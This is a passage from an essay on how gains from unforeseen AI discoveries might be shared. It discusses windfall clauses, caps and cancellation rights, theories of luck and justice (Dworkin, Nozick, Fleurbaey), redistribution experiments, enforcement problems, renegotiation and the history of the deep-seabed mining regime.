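Their refusal fits the argument for signing before anyone knows who will win. By 1979 only the United States had landed people on the Moon, and only the Soviet Union had come close to matching its space programme. Both could guess that they would pay more than they received.

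The Moon Agreement is much weaker evidence against leaving terms open. The space powers may have objected to sharing at all, in which case a treaty that fixed the public's share at 20% might have done no better. The Antarctic Treaty also left the question of resources for later, and both superpowers signed it, though it didn't commit them to share anything. Nobody has tried a version of the Moon Agreement with a named judge and a maximum payment, which might have eased some of the fears about an authority with unknown powers. Commercial mining on the Moon has not begun, so the promise to create a regime to govern it is untested even among the countries that made it.

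### Caps and cancellation

Forethought suggests two safeguards for people who might sign away something they don't understand. One is a cap on the share of their future resources they can pledge. If the cap were, say, 10%, a person who made a terrible deal would still keep at least 90%.

A cap also reduces the benefit of a deal, but even a low cap can leave most of it. In Forethought's race between two powers, suppose the winner can promise only 10% of its 10,000 units. It keeps 9,000, and the loser has 1,001 instead of 1. If each side is equally likely to win, this deal is worth as much to each as about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 5,000 for an even split and 100 for no deal. The first thousand units provide most of the benefit because the loser would otherwise have almost nothing. A capped agreement may therefore be a sensible first step for parties who don't trust their own forecasts.

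The other safeguard is the power to cancel a badly misjudged deal. The parties could give this power to a future AI model. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Society could require certain deals to allow cancellation on wider grounds, or develop stronger protections later and apply them to old agreements.

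If a citizen has sold a claim to future wealth too cheaply, cancelling the sale works well because the citizen gets the claim back. But if a judge decided in 2035 that the public had accepted far too small a share under a windfall clause, cancelling the clause would leave the company owing nothing. The agreement would have to keep the old payments running until the judge set new ones.

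## Is it fair for luck in discovery to decide who gains

An arbitrator dividing the gains from an unforeseen discovery needs some idea of what division is fair. Many people feel that a company shouldn't collect a vast fortune through a lucky break. But luck affects who gains at several points, and a rule that corrects for it at one may leave it uncorrected at another.

A company can be lucky to make a discovery, since several equally skilled laboratories may pursue the same idea and only one can get there first. Someone who took no part in the research can be lucky to own something the discovery makes valuable, such as a mineral or an archive of old recordings. People can also be lucky in whether an agreement covers the discovery. Suppose two countries each have one AI company, and the companies are equally likely to be the one that makes a surprise discovery worth 100. Only the first country's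 company has promised to split such gains equally between the two countries. The first country then gains 25 on average (an even chance of 50 or nothing), while the second gains 75 (an even chance of 100 or 50).

### Assets that a discovery makes valuable

Before 1938 uranium had few uses. Manufacturers colored glass and pottery with it, and miners dug up its ore mainly for the radium in it. In December of that year the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms can split. Within a few years the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo was supplying much of the uranium for the American atomic bomb. A Belgian company owned the mine, so its shareholders could gain from a discovery they had nothing to do with, while the Congolese workers who dug the ore had no share in its new value.

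Radio spectrum also became valuable through technology, but nobody owned it early in the twentieth century. According to Forethought, people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones have raised tens of billions. The government could sell the frequencies for the public's benefit because it had not permanently given them away. Property rights that nobody argues about at signing can therefore determine who gains from a later discovery.

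Political philosophers have asked how countries should share natural resources whose value depends on technology. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argued that no country deserves the minerals beneath it. He thought people choosing rules for the world would agree to share the benefits of resources if they didn't know what resources their own country had. O'Keefe applied similar reasoning to technology. He told the Future of Life Institute that people would probably want a more equal distribution than today's if they didn't know whether their country would industrialize early or late.

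Dividing resources only once would not achieve what Beitz wanted for long. If countries had divided the world's minerals by value in 1930, one of them might have accepted copper in exchange for its claim to uranium and lost heavily within a decade. Hillel Steiner's proposal for a global fund avoids this problem. He argues that everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. Owners should therefore pay the fund the value of the resources they own, minus whatever human work has added, and the fund should pay everyone an equal share. Suppose a discovery raises the value of a piece of land, not counting any mine built on it, from 10 to 500. The owner then owes 500 instead of 10 without a new agreement, so the fund works like a standing formula based on resources instead of profits.

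Steiner's fund would collect much less from an AI company than from the owner of a uranium deposit, because it could charge for the company's land and minerals but not for its chips and models, which people made. Chris Armstrong, in *Justice and Natural Resources* (2017), argues against equalizing natural resources separately from everything else that affects how well people live. This is probably the better approach to AI wealth. If a discovery made a mineral in a very poor country valuable, Steiner's fund would charge the owners there as much as owners in a rich country. Armstrong's approach could let the poor country keep the money, because its people would still be worse off overall.

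### Chosen and unchosen risks

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the best-known distinction between kinds of luck in a 1981 essay on equality of resources. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the gambler should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, while someone whose house is destroyed by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin thought people should generally live with their option luck, but society should compensate them for bad brute luck.

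The chance to buy insurance can turn unchosen bad luck into the result of a gamble. Suppose two people have the same chance of going blind and can buy the same insurance, but only one does. If both go blind, the uninsured person has no claim on the other, in Dworkin's view, because declining the insurance was a gamble. Nobody can insure against being blind from birth, so Dworkin imagined a market in which people could. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that one asks how much coverage the average person would have bought if nobody knew who had the condition. The state then collects the premiums and pays the benefits.

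A later version of the course, Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), raises two objections. People who never chose a policy have not taken a gamble, so imaginary insurance can't turn their brute luck into option luck. The average policy might also pay too little for what a disabled person needs. Both objections would apply to an AI agreement that set the public's share this way. For example, a translator who loses her job in 2035 might receive only half of her wages because the average person in 2026 would have insured only that much, even though she never chose that policy and may need more.

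Dworkin also attacked what he called the starting-gate theory, under which people begin with equal shares and then keep whatever they gain without cheating or stealing. He imagined shipwrecked people who auction an island's resources on equal terms when they land. He argued that the day of landing is an arbitrary moment to switch from requiring equal shares to letting people keep their gains. If justice requires an equal auction on that day, it should require new ones from time to time. If people may later keep whatever skill and luck bring them, it is hard to see why they needed an equal auction in the first place.

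This objection to a single cash payment at signing is serious but weaker than it looks, because the signing date of an AI agreement need not be arbitrary. It may be the last day on which nobody knows who will win. Dworkin also didn't want society to keep redividing everything equally, since that would take from people who had chosen to work harder or spend less. He proposed taxes modeled on the premiums in his imaginary insurance market, which resemble a standing formula more than an open-ended right to reopen the terms.

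### Is a surprise discovery brute luck?

Someone who wants later discoveries to reopen the terms could argue from Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. On this view, the people who signed accepted only the risks they could see. Nobody could insure against a discovery that nobody could imagine, so the gains from it are brute luck, and everyone should share them under new terms.

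People can insure against an effect without knowing its cause, so the claim about insurance is too strong. Insurers sell "all-risks" policies, which cover any accidental damage they don't explicitly exclude. Suppose 100 countries each have a 1% chance of owning a mineral that some future discovery will make worth 1,000. Without naming the mineral or the discovery, they could agree that the lucky country will put 900 into a pool and that every country will receive 9 from it. A windfall function works the same way, since it counts profits from any source.

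Signers also know there will be surprises. An investor who buys shares in an AI laboratory is partly betting on discoveries that nobody can yet describe, much as someone who buys land "with everything beneath it" is betting on what may be found there. If those discoveries make the investor rich, that looks like option luck.

However, a person can choose a risk without choosing how large it turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the example of a woman who cultivates a taste for spending her free time driving, with good reason to expect gas to stay cheap. The price then soars. She chose the hobby, but she neither chose nor controlled the price rise, so one could say she had "bad price luck". A company that promised the public 20% up to a fixed cap, and then became ten times as valuable as anyone expected, has had similar good luck.

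The argument is much stronger for people who never signed. A company and its investors could have declined the gamble, but most people whose jobs depend on AI could not. No ordinary insurance policy will replace a translator's wages for 30 years, and no insurer could pay if AI took half the world's jobs at once. These losses are brute luck even if experts predicted the discovery that caused them. Who had a real choice therefore seems more important than which discoveries were surprising.

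Even unanimous consent may carry little moral weight. Suppose two companies agree that whoever makes the next major discovery will keep all the gains, and each signs because it is 80% sure of winning. They can't both be right. Mongin (2016) calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues it has no normative standing. The winner would have a better claim to the gains if both companies had agreed on the odds and still preferred the gamble.

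In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey goes further, arguing that people should never be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky, even after a gamble they chose. If he is right, the public's claim doesn't depend on what the signers foresaw, and nobody has to prove that a discovery was new. Fleurbaey adds that his preferred sharing rules sometimes lead to policies similar to those based on option luck, so his disagreement with Dworkin may be smaller in practice than in theory.

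Discoveries also take effort and risk. A company's researchers may have worked for years, and its investors may have paid for a dozen failures first. One way to separate effort and risk from luck is to compare the winner with the losers. Suppose three equally good laboratories each spend 100 on the same problem, each has a one-in-three chance of solving it first, and the winner gains 9,000. A prize of 300 would let each laboratory break even on average. The winner's effort and risk may justify several times that amount, but the losing laboratories made the same effort and took the same risk, so effort and risk can't explain why the winner should have all 9,000.

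In practice, the three laboratories are rarely so alike, and the winner will usually say that it had better people. John Rawls replied to arguments like this by treating talent as the result of a "natural lottery" that nobody deserves to win. But upbringing and circumstances also affect how hard people work, so a rule that lets people keep only what owes nothing to luck might leave them with nothing. Even a supporter of sharing therefore has to let the discoverer keep some gains that luck made possible.

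### Nozick's objection

Robert Nozick denied that one person's luck gives others a claim to the gains. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people may keep what they acquire fairly or receive through voluntary exchange. In his example, a society starts with whatever distribution of money its members consider fair. A million people then each choose to pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play, making him $250,000 richer. To restore the original distribution, the government would have to forbid such payments or take the money back, and it would have to keep interfering as people made new exchanges.

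This objection is weak against a re-trigger that a company has accepted in a contract. Suppose Chamberlain had promised half of his extra income to a hospital before the season began. By collecting its half, the hospital would be enforcing a voluntary exchange rather than interfering with one. Nozick's theory allows people to give away what they own, and a company can give away part of what it may own later.

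The objection is more serious if a government imposes the same terms on a company that refused to sign. A defender of such a law could say that a payment due only after an enormous gain is far from constant interference. A company might owe it once or twice in a decade, while it pays ordinary taxes every year. This would not have persuaded Nozick, who compared taxes on earnings to forced labor, but it is a good reply to anyone who accepts ordinary taxes and objects only to new taxes on discoveries.

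Nozick also limited what a discoverer can claim. He suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention independently. After that, the first inventor's monopoly would leave other people worse off than if the inventor had never existed. By this reasoning, an AI company in a close race, whose rival would have made the same discovery six months later, could fairly claim about six months of exclusive profits. This would justify letting others use the discovery afterwards, but it would not by itself entitle the public to a payment.

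### Fair chances and fair results

A race can give every competitor the same chance and still leave one of them with everything. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether we judge it by the chances people had (ex ante) or by what they end up with (ex post). *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) set out a simple case that economists still argue about. The version in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) has one prize and two people, Ann and Bob. The numbers are their levels of well-being.

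| Choice | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

The total is 4 in every case, so someone who cares only about total well-being has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Someone who looks only at the final distribution would disagree, since one person gets everything either way.

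If the coin toss is fairer, however, Bob can ask for another one as soon as he loses. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) repeats a story about this from the economist Mark Machina. A mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abby the treat, so she ought to toss again. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance". The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal defended a similar answer. One toss is enough if a fair decision may depend on the past.

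The winner of an AI race could say the same to a rival that wanted to reopen the terms. It would be a poor answer to the public, because most people never had any prospect of owning the winning company. For them, the race is more like handing Ann the prize. In their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Huang and Manning favor equal opportunity beforehand over equal outcomes afterwards, and suggest sharing computing power and investing in training so that more people can take part in developing AI. Such measures would make fixed terms easier to defend, but they would be unlikely to give a farmer in Malawi anything like the chances of an engineer in San Francisco.

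Judging only by people's chances can also have strange results. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. Suppose everyone's well-being is 5 today. After the change, half of the people will have 10 and the other half nothing, and each half is equally likely to be the lucky one. Every person still has an expected well-being of 5, so the change looks harmless if one considers only individual prospects, even though everybody knows it will leave half the population with nothing.

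Fleurbaey instead considers each possible result separately. He finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as that result if everyone had it, then averages these levels over all the possible results. A standard formula for the equal level is φ⁻¹(average of φ(*u*)), where *u* is each person's well-being and φ is a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, such as the square root. With square roots, a world in which half the people have 10 and half have nothing is as good as one in which everyone has 2.5. The climate change therefore cuts the value of the future in half.

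The same method permits a gamble that everyone wins or loses together. If everyone had an even chance of rising together to 12 or falling together to 1, the average would be 6.5, which is better than 5. For AI, this means an unforeseen discovery gives a reason to share again when it divides people into winners and losers, but not when it helps or hurts everyone equally.

### Deciding as one would with full information

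Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) use a medical example in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* to defend giving priority to results. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind without treatment. A stranger called Teresa can give both boys the same medicine, chosen from two. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment. The second gives one boy perfect sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, and each boy has an equal chance of either result.

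| Medicine | Luckier boy's well-being | Other boy's well-being | Expected well-being of each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unequal | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |

The unequal medicine gives each boy slightly better prospects. Under a common principle called ex ante Pareto, Teresa should therefore choose it. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she cares enough about equality to prefer the equal medicine if she knew which boy would lose, whether it was Adam or Bill. They argue that since she knows what she would choose with full information, it would be irrational to choose anything else now.

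Two countries could face a similar choice. If sharing is costly, both may expect to do slightly better under terms that let each keep its own discoveries. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning would still favor sharing, provided we would want to help the loser whichever country it was. But if the parties can predict at signing that they will want the winner to pay 20%, they can write 20% into the agreement then instead of waiting for a discovery.

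The principle does not settle the matter when the right choice depends on what is discovered. For instance, a machine that replaces workers may justify a higher rate than a new drug, and nobody can tell at signing which will arrive. The parties then have a good reason to leave the rate open within limits, though they can still agree at signing that the winner will pay something.

The conclusion is easier to accept in Teresa's case than it would be for a company, because she rightfully controls the medicine and the boys are too young to decide for themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively extend their argument to adults, partly because respect for autonomy requires deference only on choices that people have a right to make. A company bargaining over its own profits can claim that right.

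Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that an agent acting for both people may have good reason to do what both want, but they think public officials have wider duties. They give the example of an American task force that in 2009 advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. They argue that the task force should also have considered the women who would end up worst off. A government that negotiates with AI companies has a similar responsibility to the citizens who will lose most.

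Fair chances can still count for something under Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle. Teresa could describe the unlucky boy's result as "a severe impairment after an even chance of perfect sight" and judge it less unfair than the same impairment with no chance of anything better. If she gave this enough weight, she could choose the unequal medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't settle how much weight it deserves. A lost chance may be worth a good deal to the AI companies, but it can't compensate people who never had one.

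### Experiments on luck and redistribution

Ordinary people also disagree about whether to judge by chances or by results. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied how people share money after taking risks, testing both people with a stake in the result and impartial spectators. Many participants cared only about the opportunities people had at the start, but most favored some redistribution afterwards.

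Many participants also distinguished inequality due to luck from inequality due to choice. Suppose two people gamble, and one wins 10 while the other gets nothing. Only luck separates them. If a third person turned down the gamble and took a safe 4, the difference between that person and the winner also reflects a choice. Dworkin draws a similar distinction, but he would generally let the gamblers' results stand. People who are reluctant to accept differences due to luck may instead want the winner to share with the loser.

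Andreoni and colleagues studied whether people change their minds as the results of chance become known. Their 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, each allocated ten lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families. A computer had already allocated another ten, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. If the computer had given eight tickets to one family and two to the other, the participant could equalize their chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second.

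In one group, 67% of the first allocations gave the two families exactly equal chances. If the winning ticket was among the ten a participant had allocated, the researchers then said so, without revealing which ticket it was, and unexpectedly let the participant change the allocation. Participants changed 68% of these allocations, usually to five tickets for each family. Across the four main groups, participants switched from equal chances overall to an equal split of their own ten tickets in 44% of cases. They chose equal chances overall and kept them in only 17%. Participants who had already practiced deciding at the later stage still switched often.

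These changes seem fair at the time, but they alter the original odds. Suppose family A holds the computer's tickets and a participant gives the other ten to family B, so each family has a 50% chance. If the participant always splits those ten equally between the families after learning that one of them has won, A's overall chance rises to 75%, because A wins whenever the computer's tickets win and half the time when they don't. The agreement that bound only one of two countries had the same flaw. A promise to share after some discoveries but not others can favor one side even when each later decision looks impartial.

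The participants mostly didn't regard their switches as mistakes. In a group of 72 who could give up the opportunity to revise, participants chose to give it up 41% of the time and to keep it 30% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. But those who had switched most consistently in earlier rounds kept the opportunity more than half the time and gave it up only 17% of the time. The researchers also asked 46 other participants to decide in advance what to do if one of their own tickets won. In 57% of the plans, they split those tickets equally, and in 16% they kept the overall chances equal.

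Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of treating equally deserving people equally at the moment of decision. They warn that a society of such people might design policies for equal opportunity, then undermine them by consensus once winners emerge. An AI agreement that promised never to reopen could be undermined in the same way. Since so many participants planned their revisions in advance, a clause written at signing that reopens the terms after new discoveries might fit people's sense of fairness better.

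Participants in these experiments had much less at stake than the parties to an AI agreement would, because they were dividing a $10 donation between strangers and had no money of their own to lose. They did take the task seriously. When the researchers offered another group a larger prize of $15 for moving all ten tickets to the family they had treated less favorably, participants refused 47% of the time. But refusing cost the families money, not the participants. The researchers had also chosen families who looked equally deserving, whereas an AI company will argue that it deserves more because it did the work.

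The timing also differs. Participants in the lottery experiment revised their allocations before any family learned that it had won, whereas a re-trigger would take money from a company that already knew it had made the discovery. The experiment by Cappelen and colleagues is closer in timing because people redistributed after the results were in, but the sums were again small.

Andreoni and colleagues know of only one earlier experiment on such reversals, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2016). In that study, two players divided outcomes in which they had a stake, and they revised their choices with only modest frequency. The comparison is imperfect because players could also change their minds out of self-interest or new expectations about each other. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a winning company would give up its own gains as readily as a student reassigns a stranger's lottery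 tickets.

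## Who sets the terms after a discovery

A student in an experiment loses nothing by reassigning a stranger's lottery tickets, but someone who wants to share the gains from an AI discovery has to get them from the company that made it. The discovery may have made that company much stronger. The company could hire more lawyers, threaten to move abroad, or offer governments technology they badly want. In an extreme case, it may no longer need to obey a court.

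A company this strong could also refuse to pay under a fixed formula, but everyone could see that it had broken its promise. If a discovery reopens the terms, the company can get much the same result without breaking any promise, by bargaining hard or influencing the judge.

### A search for loopholes worth trillions

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem in a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later posted online as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined a company that signs a windfall clause and eventually earns $11 trillion a year in profit. He thought the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. The drafters might have only $10 million, a millionth as much, to write a clause that could withstand that challenge, because they would be writing it before anyone knows whether the windfall will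 come.

Leike doubted that courts had ever faced a mismatch of a million to one. When American states won a $206 billion settlement from the tobacco companies, the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. At a million to one, the tobacco companies would have had about $8,000 for their defense. Even in the "McLibel" case, the ratio was below a thousand to one. McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners over a leaflet, and the campaigners spent about £30,000 in ten years.

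The $10 trillion figure applies to a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion, like the one Bostrom imagined. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative bands and their forecast for 2060, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $1.69 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. This is still 169,000 times the drafters' budget, though lawyers could hardly use so much money. One reader replied to Leike's critique that extra legal spending helps less and less, until the result depends mostly on the judge and the facts. The company may do more damage outside court, for example by funding a campaign to get lawmakers to cancel its debt.

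The recipients would also have trillions at stake. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that they would have just as much reason to spend heavily, if they could raise the money. Paolo Bova expected that a world rich enough to produce such profits would also have rich governments that might help the recipients. O'Keefe agreed, and said this was partly why the critique didn't convince him.

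He also suggested that the clause pay one recipient or a small number, because millions of separate claimants would struggle to organize a lawsuit. He would also require the company to cover the legal costs of anyone trying to enforce the clause, and would borrow terms from loan contracts on accounting and where the company is based. His "gold standard" is to turn the right to the payments into a security, because investors who bought it would have both the money and the motive to sue. But if the recipients sold the security while a windfall still looked unlikely, they would get a low price and the investors would collect most of the windfall.

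### What a court could order

Even a recipient that wins in court may get little. In English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. This works well enough once a company has reported windfall profits, because a judge can calculate the debt from the formula. But if the company breaks the agreement earlier, for instance by secretly selling its best technology, the court must value payments that might never have fallen due, and it ignores any chance it considers "remote speculation". Before any windfall, a claim that a company was about to earn more than 1% of world output could sound absurd.

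Suppose such a sale deprives the recipients of a 30% chance of receiving 1,000. A judge could award them 300 for that loss, or nothing if the claim seems fanciful. If the company thinks the two rulings are equally likely, breaking the agreement will cost it 150 on average, plus legal fees, compared with 300 for keeping it. Lawyers call it "efficient breach" when a party breaks a contract because paying damages costs less than keeping it.

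Courts can also order a company to keep a promise, but an English court will normally refuse if damages are adequate or if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise. It will also refuse if the order would force the company to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith. Suppose company A suspects that one of its laboratories is close to a breakthrough. It sells the laboratory to company B for shares in B, then distributes those shares to its own shareholders. A's shareholders can still profit from the breakthrough, but B never signed the clause. To get an order against the sale, the recipients would have to prove what the laboratory was worth and that both A and B acted in bad faith.

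Good drafting would help. The recipients could give something of value in return for the promise, and the parties could let experts calculate any damages. The company could also promise a special class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order delivery of something that nobody can buy elsewhere. None of these measures would stop a sale to an honest buyer. Other common-law countries calculate damages on broadly similar principles, so choosing a different law may not help much.

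### The danger in flexible terms

O'Keefe's answer to ignorance at signing was to leave some binding decisions until later. When he published *Stable Agreements* online, a commenter worried that this could make things worse. One group might become dramatically more powerful soon after advanced AI arrives, and the commenter thought it would be very useful to be confident that this group would keep its earlier promises to share resources and not harm others. Contracts that are easier to change give less of that confidence.

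O'Keefe replied that a later decision under an agreed procedure settles the terms rather than changing them. But he accepted that a powerful company might exploit flexible terms, and that this danger is sometimes too great for flexibility to be worthwhile. The danger has to be weighed against the harm rigid terms could do if they depend on an assumption that advanced AI is likely to overturn.

Suppose that when the invented company grows from 100 to 10,000, a standing formula has an 80% chance of capturing the surprise discovery and paying the public 1,900, and a 20% chance of missing most of the value and paying 200. The formula is worth 1,560 on average. An independent judge would award 2,000, while a judge under the company's influence would award nothing. The public should therefore prefer the judge only if the chance of independence is above 78%. If the formula has only a 50% chance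 of capturing the discovery, that threshold falls to about 53%.

The public could reduce this risk by keeping the formula as a minimum and allowing the judge only to add to it. A judge who favored the company could then withhold the extra payment but not the basic one. The company would probably ask for something in return, such as a maximum payment.

### Control over the money

A company that pays the full amount may still choose who benefits. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the pseudonymous writer Larks argues that a windfall clause could make managers more powerful. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally has a claim to 10% of its profits. If the clause sends half the profits to good causes, the chief executive's personal share falls to 5% of the profits, but they may gain control over how to spend the other 50%. They couldn't spend that money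 on personal luxuries, but they could spend it on political causes, which matter more to many very rich people.

Bova and colleagues found that a windfall clause should make companies race less, because the winner keeps less. Larks expects the opposite if managers control the donations, because the losers would then see a rival spend trillions on causes they may oppose. Ordinary shareholders would also lose profits that now reach many people through pension and index funds.

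Readers suggested several solutions. One was to have the board oversee the donations, but Larks replied that many technology companies have weak boards, either because the founders hold extra votes or because the directors are friends of the founders. Another was to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks thought this would improve chief executives' incentives but make the clause less distinctive, since shareholders who already give to charity could count the windfall as their usual donations.

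The reader who suggested letting shareholders decide also pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying the money to a trust outside the company's control. This answers the objection well for their design. Larks replied that the criticism was aimed at companies' actual practice, and knew of no company that had promised a windfall and then set up a legally binding trust. Managers would also have much influence over who ran such a trust. The concern applies to Anthropic's plan of October 2026, which would put the public benefit fund inside the company.

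Larks would prefer to name the beneficiaries in advance, for example with equal cash payments to everyone in the world. If every company named the same beneficiaries, its managers would have much less to gain from winning. This is a strong reason to settle at signing who receives the money, even if the parties leave the amount open.

### Reopening the terms on a fixed date

Under Forethought's staged renegotiation, two powers settle only the first 20 years or so and then bargain again. This gives each side time to learn whether it can trust its AI systems' advice. It also gives both a reason to race, because the new terms will favor whichever side is stronger when talks resume.

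In Forethought's example of two powers dividing 10,000 units, an even split gives each side 5,000. If one side had an 80% chance of winning when talks began, and the two split the gain from a deal equally, that side would get about 5,790. It could therefore spend up to about 790 units on raising its chance from 50% to 80% without ending up worse off. If both sides spent 500 units this way, their chances would still be even and the spending would be wasted.

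The Antarctic Treaty's option of a review after 30 years did not lead to such a race. The treaty took effect in 1961, so from 1991 any of the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs could call a review conference, but none has. In 1991 they instead agreed on a protocol that bans mining, and any of them can ask for a review of that protocol from 2048.

The Antarctic Treaty is limited evidence that fixed dates are safe. Nobody was close to mining Antarctica at a profit, and no country could become dominant by getting there first. The treaty also didn't expire after 30 years, so a country that disliked the results of a conference could have kept the old terms for a while and had less reason to prepare for a fight. Forethought's warning about racing applies most to agreements that will lapse.

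A duty to renegotiate usually includes several more specific duties. *Stable Agreements* lists 19 that the legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger found in international contracts, including giving reasons for proposals, producing relevant information and avoiding needless delay. Another is not to create "established facts" during the talks, which could be very important for AI because a company might spread its discovery through the whole economy while negotiators were still meeting. But if the talks fail, a party owes damages only in exceptional cases, such as gross bad faith.

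### Agreements that either side can leave

Economists have studied risk-sharing agreements that no court can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988), Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall considered a worker and an employer who can each leave whenever the market offers something better. They found that the best agreement keeps the wage constant until one side would rather leave, then changes it just enough to make that side stay. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), Narayana Kocherlakota extended this kind of analysis to people who share their incomes with each other.

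Suppose companies A and B earn 100 a year by working together and agree to split it evenly. If they separated, their combined earnings would fall, but A might earn a lot more than B. The table shows how the terms would change if nobody could enforce the original agreement. For simplicity, each company considers only that year's earnings.

| Situation | A could earn alone | B could earn alone | A's share | B's share |
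|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| A makes a small discovery | 45 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| A makes a major discovery | 70 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| A's lead disappears | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A's small discovery doesn't change the 50–50 split, because A still does better by staying in the agreement. After the major discovery, A would leave unless it got at least 70, so B gives up 20. When A's lead disappears, B can demand 40, so the split moves only to 60–40, not all the way back to 50–50.

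A major discovery reopens the terms here in favor of the company that made it. People who want discoveries to trigger new sharing want the opposite. OpenAI also changed its profit cap in its own favor, loosening it and then dropping it as extreme profits became easier to imagine.

Terms can also shift in favor of a once-weak party if its alternatives improve. Many newly independent countries renegotiated contracts that colonial governments had granted to foreign companies. *Stable Agreements* quotes a legal scholar who wrote that such terms "could hardly survive the collapse of colonialism". The public's position could improve similarly if governments found a reliable way to jointly tax AI companies.

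People who expect to need each other later may share even without a court to enforce it. In a simple example, one of two farmers harvests 15 each year and the other harvests 5, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. If they value food logarithmically, handing over 5 lowers the lucky farmer's well-being by about 0.405 units that year, while equal sharing raises each farmer's well-being by about 0.144 units a year on average. The lucky farmer will share equally if each year counts for at least about 74% as much as the year before, because the future benefits then add up to at least 0.405. If each year counts for only 60% as much, the lucky farmer will regularly hand over at most about 2.

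Real villages seem to work partly like this. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested the theory on household records from three Indian villages (*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, 2002). The theory fully explained how families' consumption responded to changes in their income over time, but not how consumption was distributed among households.

The farmers keep sharing because each of them may need help in a later year. If one of them learned that he would harvest 15 every year from then on, the insurance would be worth nothing to him and he would stop sharing. A decisive AI discovery could have the same effect, because the company or country that made it would no longer expect to need help.

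Forethought suggests that great powers could prevent this by growing at the same pace, with each side ready to retaliate against small violations. Each would need to see what the other was doing, care enough about future cooperation, and be unable to win through a single violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear weapons so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Forethought worries that a similar balance in AI would be fragile, because one side might build the decisive technology in secret. The public is in an even weaker position when it deals with a company, because it usually can't retaliate except through a government.

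### What happened to the deep seabed

Governments have already tried to agree on how to share wealth from a resource before anyone could exploit it. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people expected companies to make fortunes from the nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese in nodules on the deep ocean floor. In the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments declared the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind and set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries.

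The original terms were demanding for mining companies. A company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value and leave one for developing countries or the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining business. It also had to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if the Enterprise couldn't get it elsewhere, and pay an annual fee of $1 million. Limits on production protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

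The convention also contained something close to an open provision for renegotiating its terms. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If the conference failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the member countries could adopt changes, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. A United Nations record of the negotiations describes a proposal, left out of the final text, that would have required every member to ratify a change before it took effect.

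The United States refused to sign because Ronald Reagan's government objected to the duty to sell technology, the production limits and the possibility of other countries changing the rules without American consent. Almost none of the other rich industrial countries had ratified the convention by the early 1990s, which left the Authority without the countries most able to pay for it or to mine the seabed.

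The UN Secretary-General then held four years of informal talks, which led to the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*. The industrial countries wanted most of the changes.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise if necessary | No such duty |
| Production | Limits protect mines on land | No limits, but restrictions on subsidies |
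| The Enterprise | Member countries must help fund its first mine | No duty to fund it |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | No fee until commercial production, at a rate set later |
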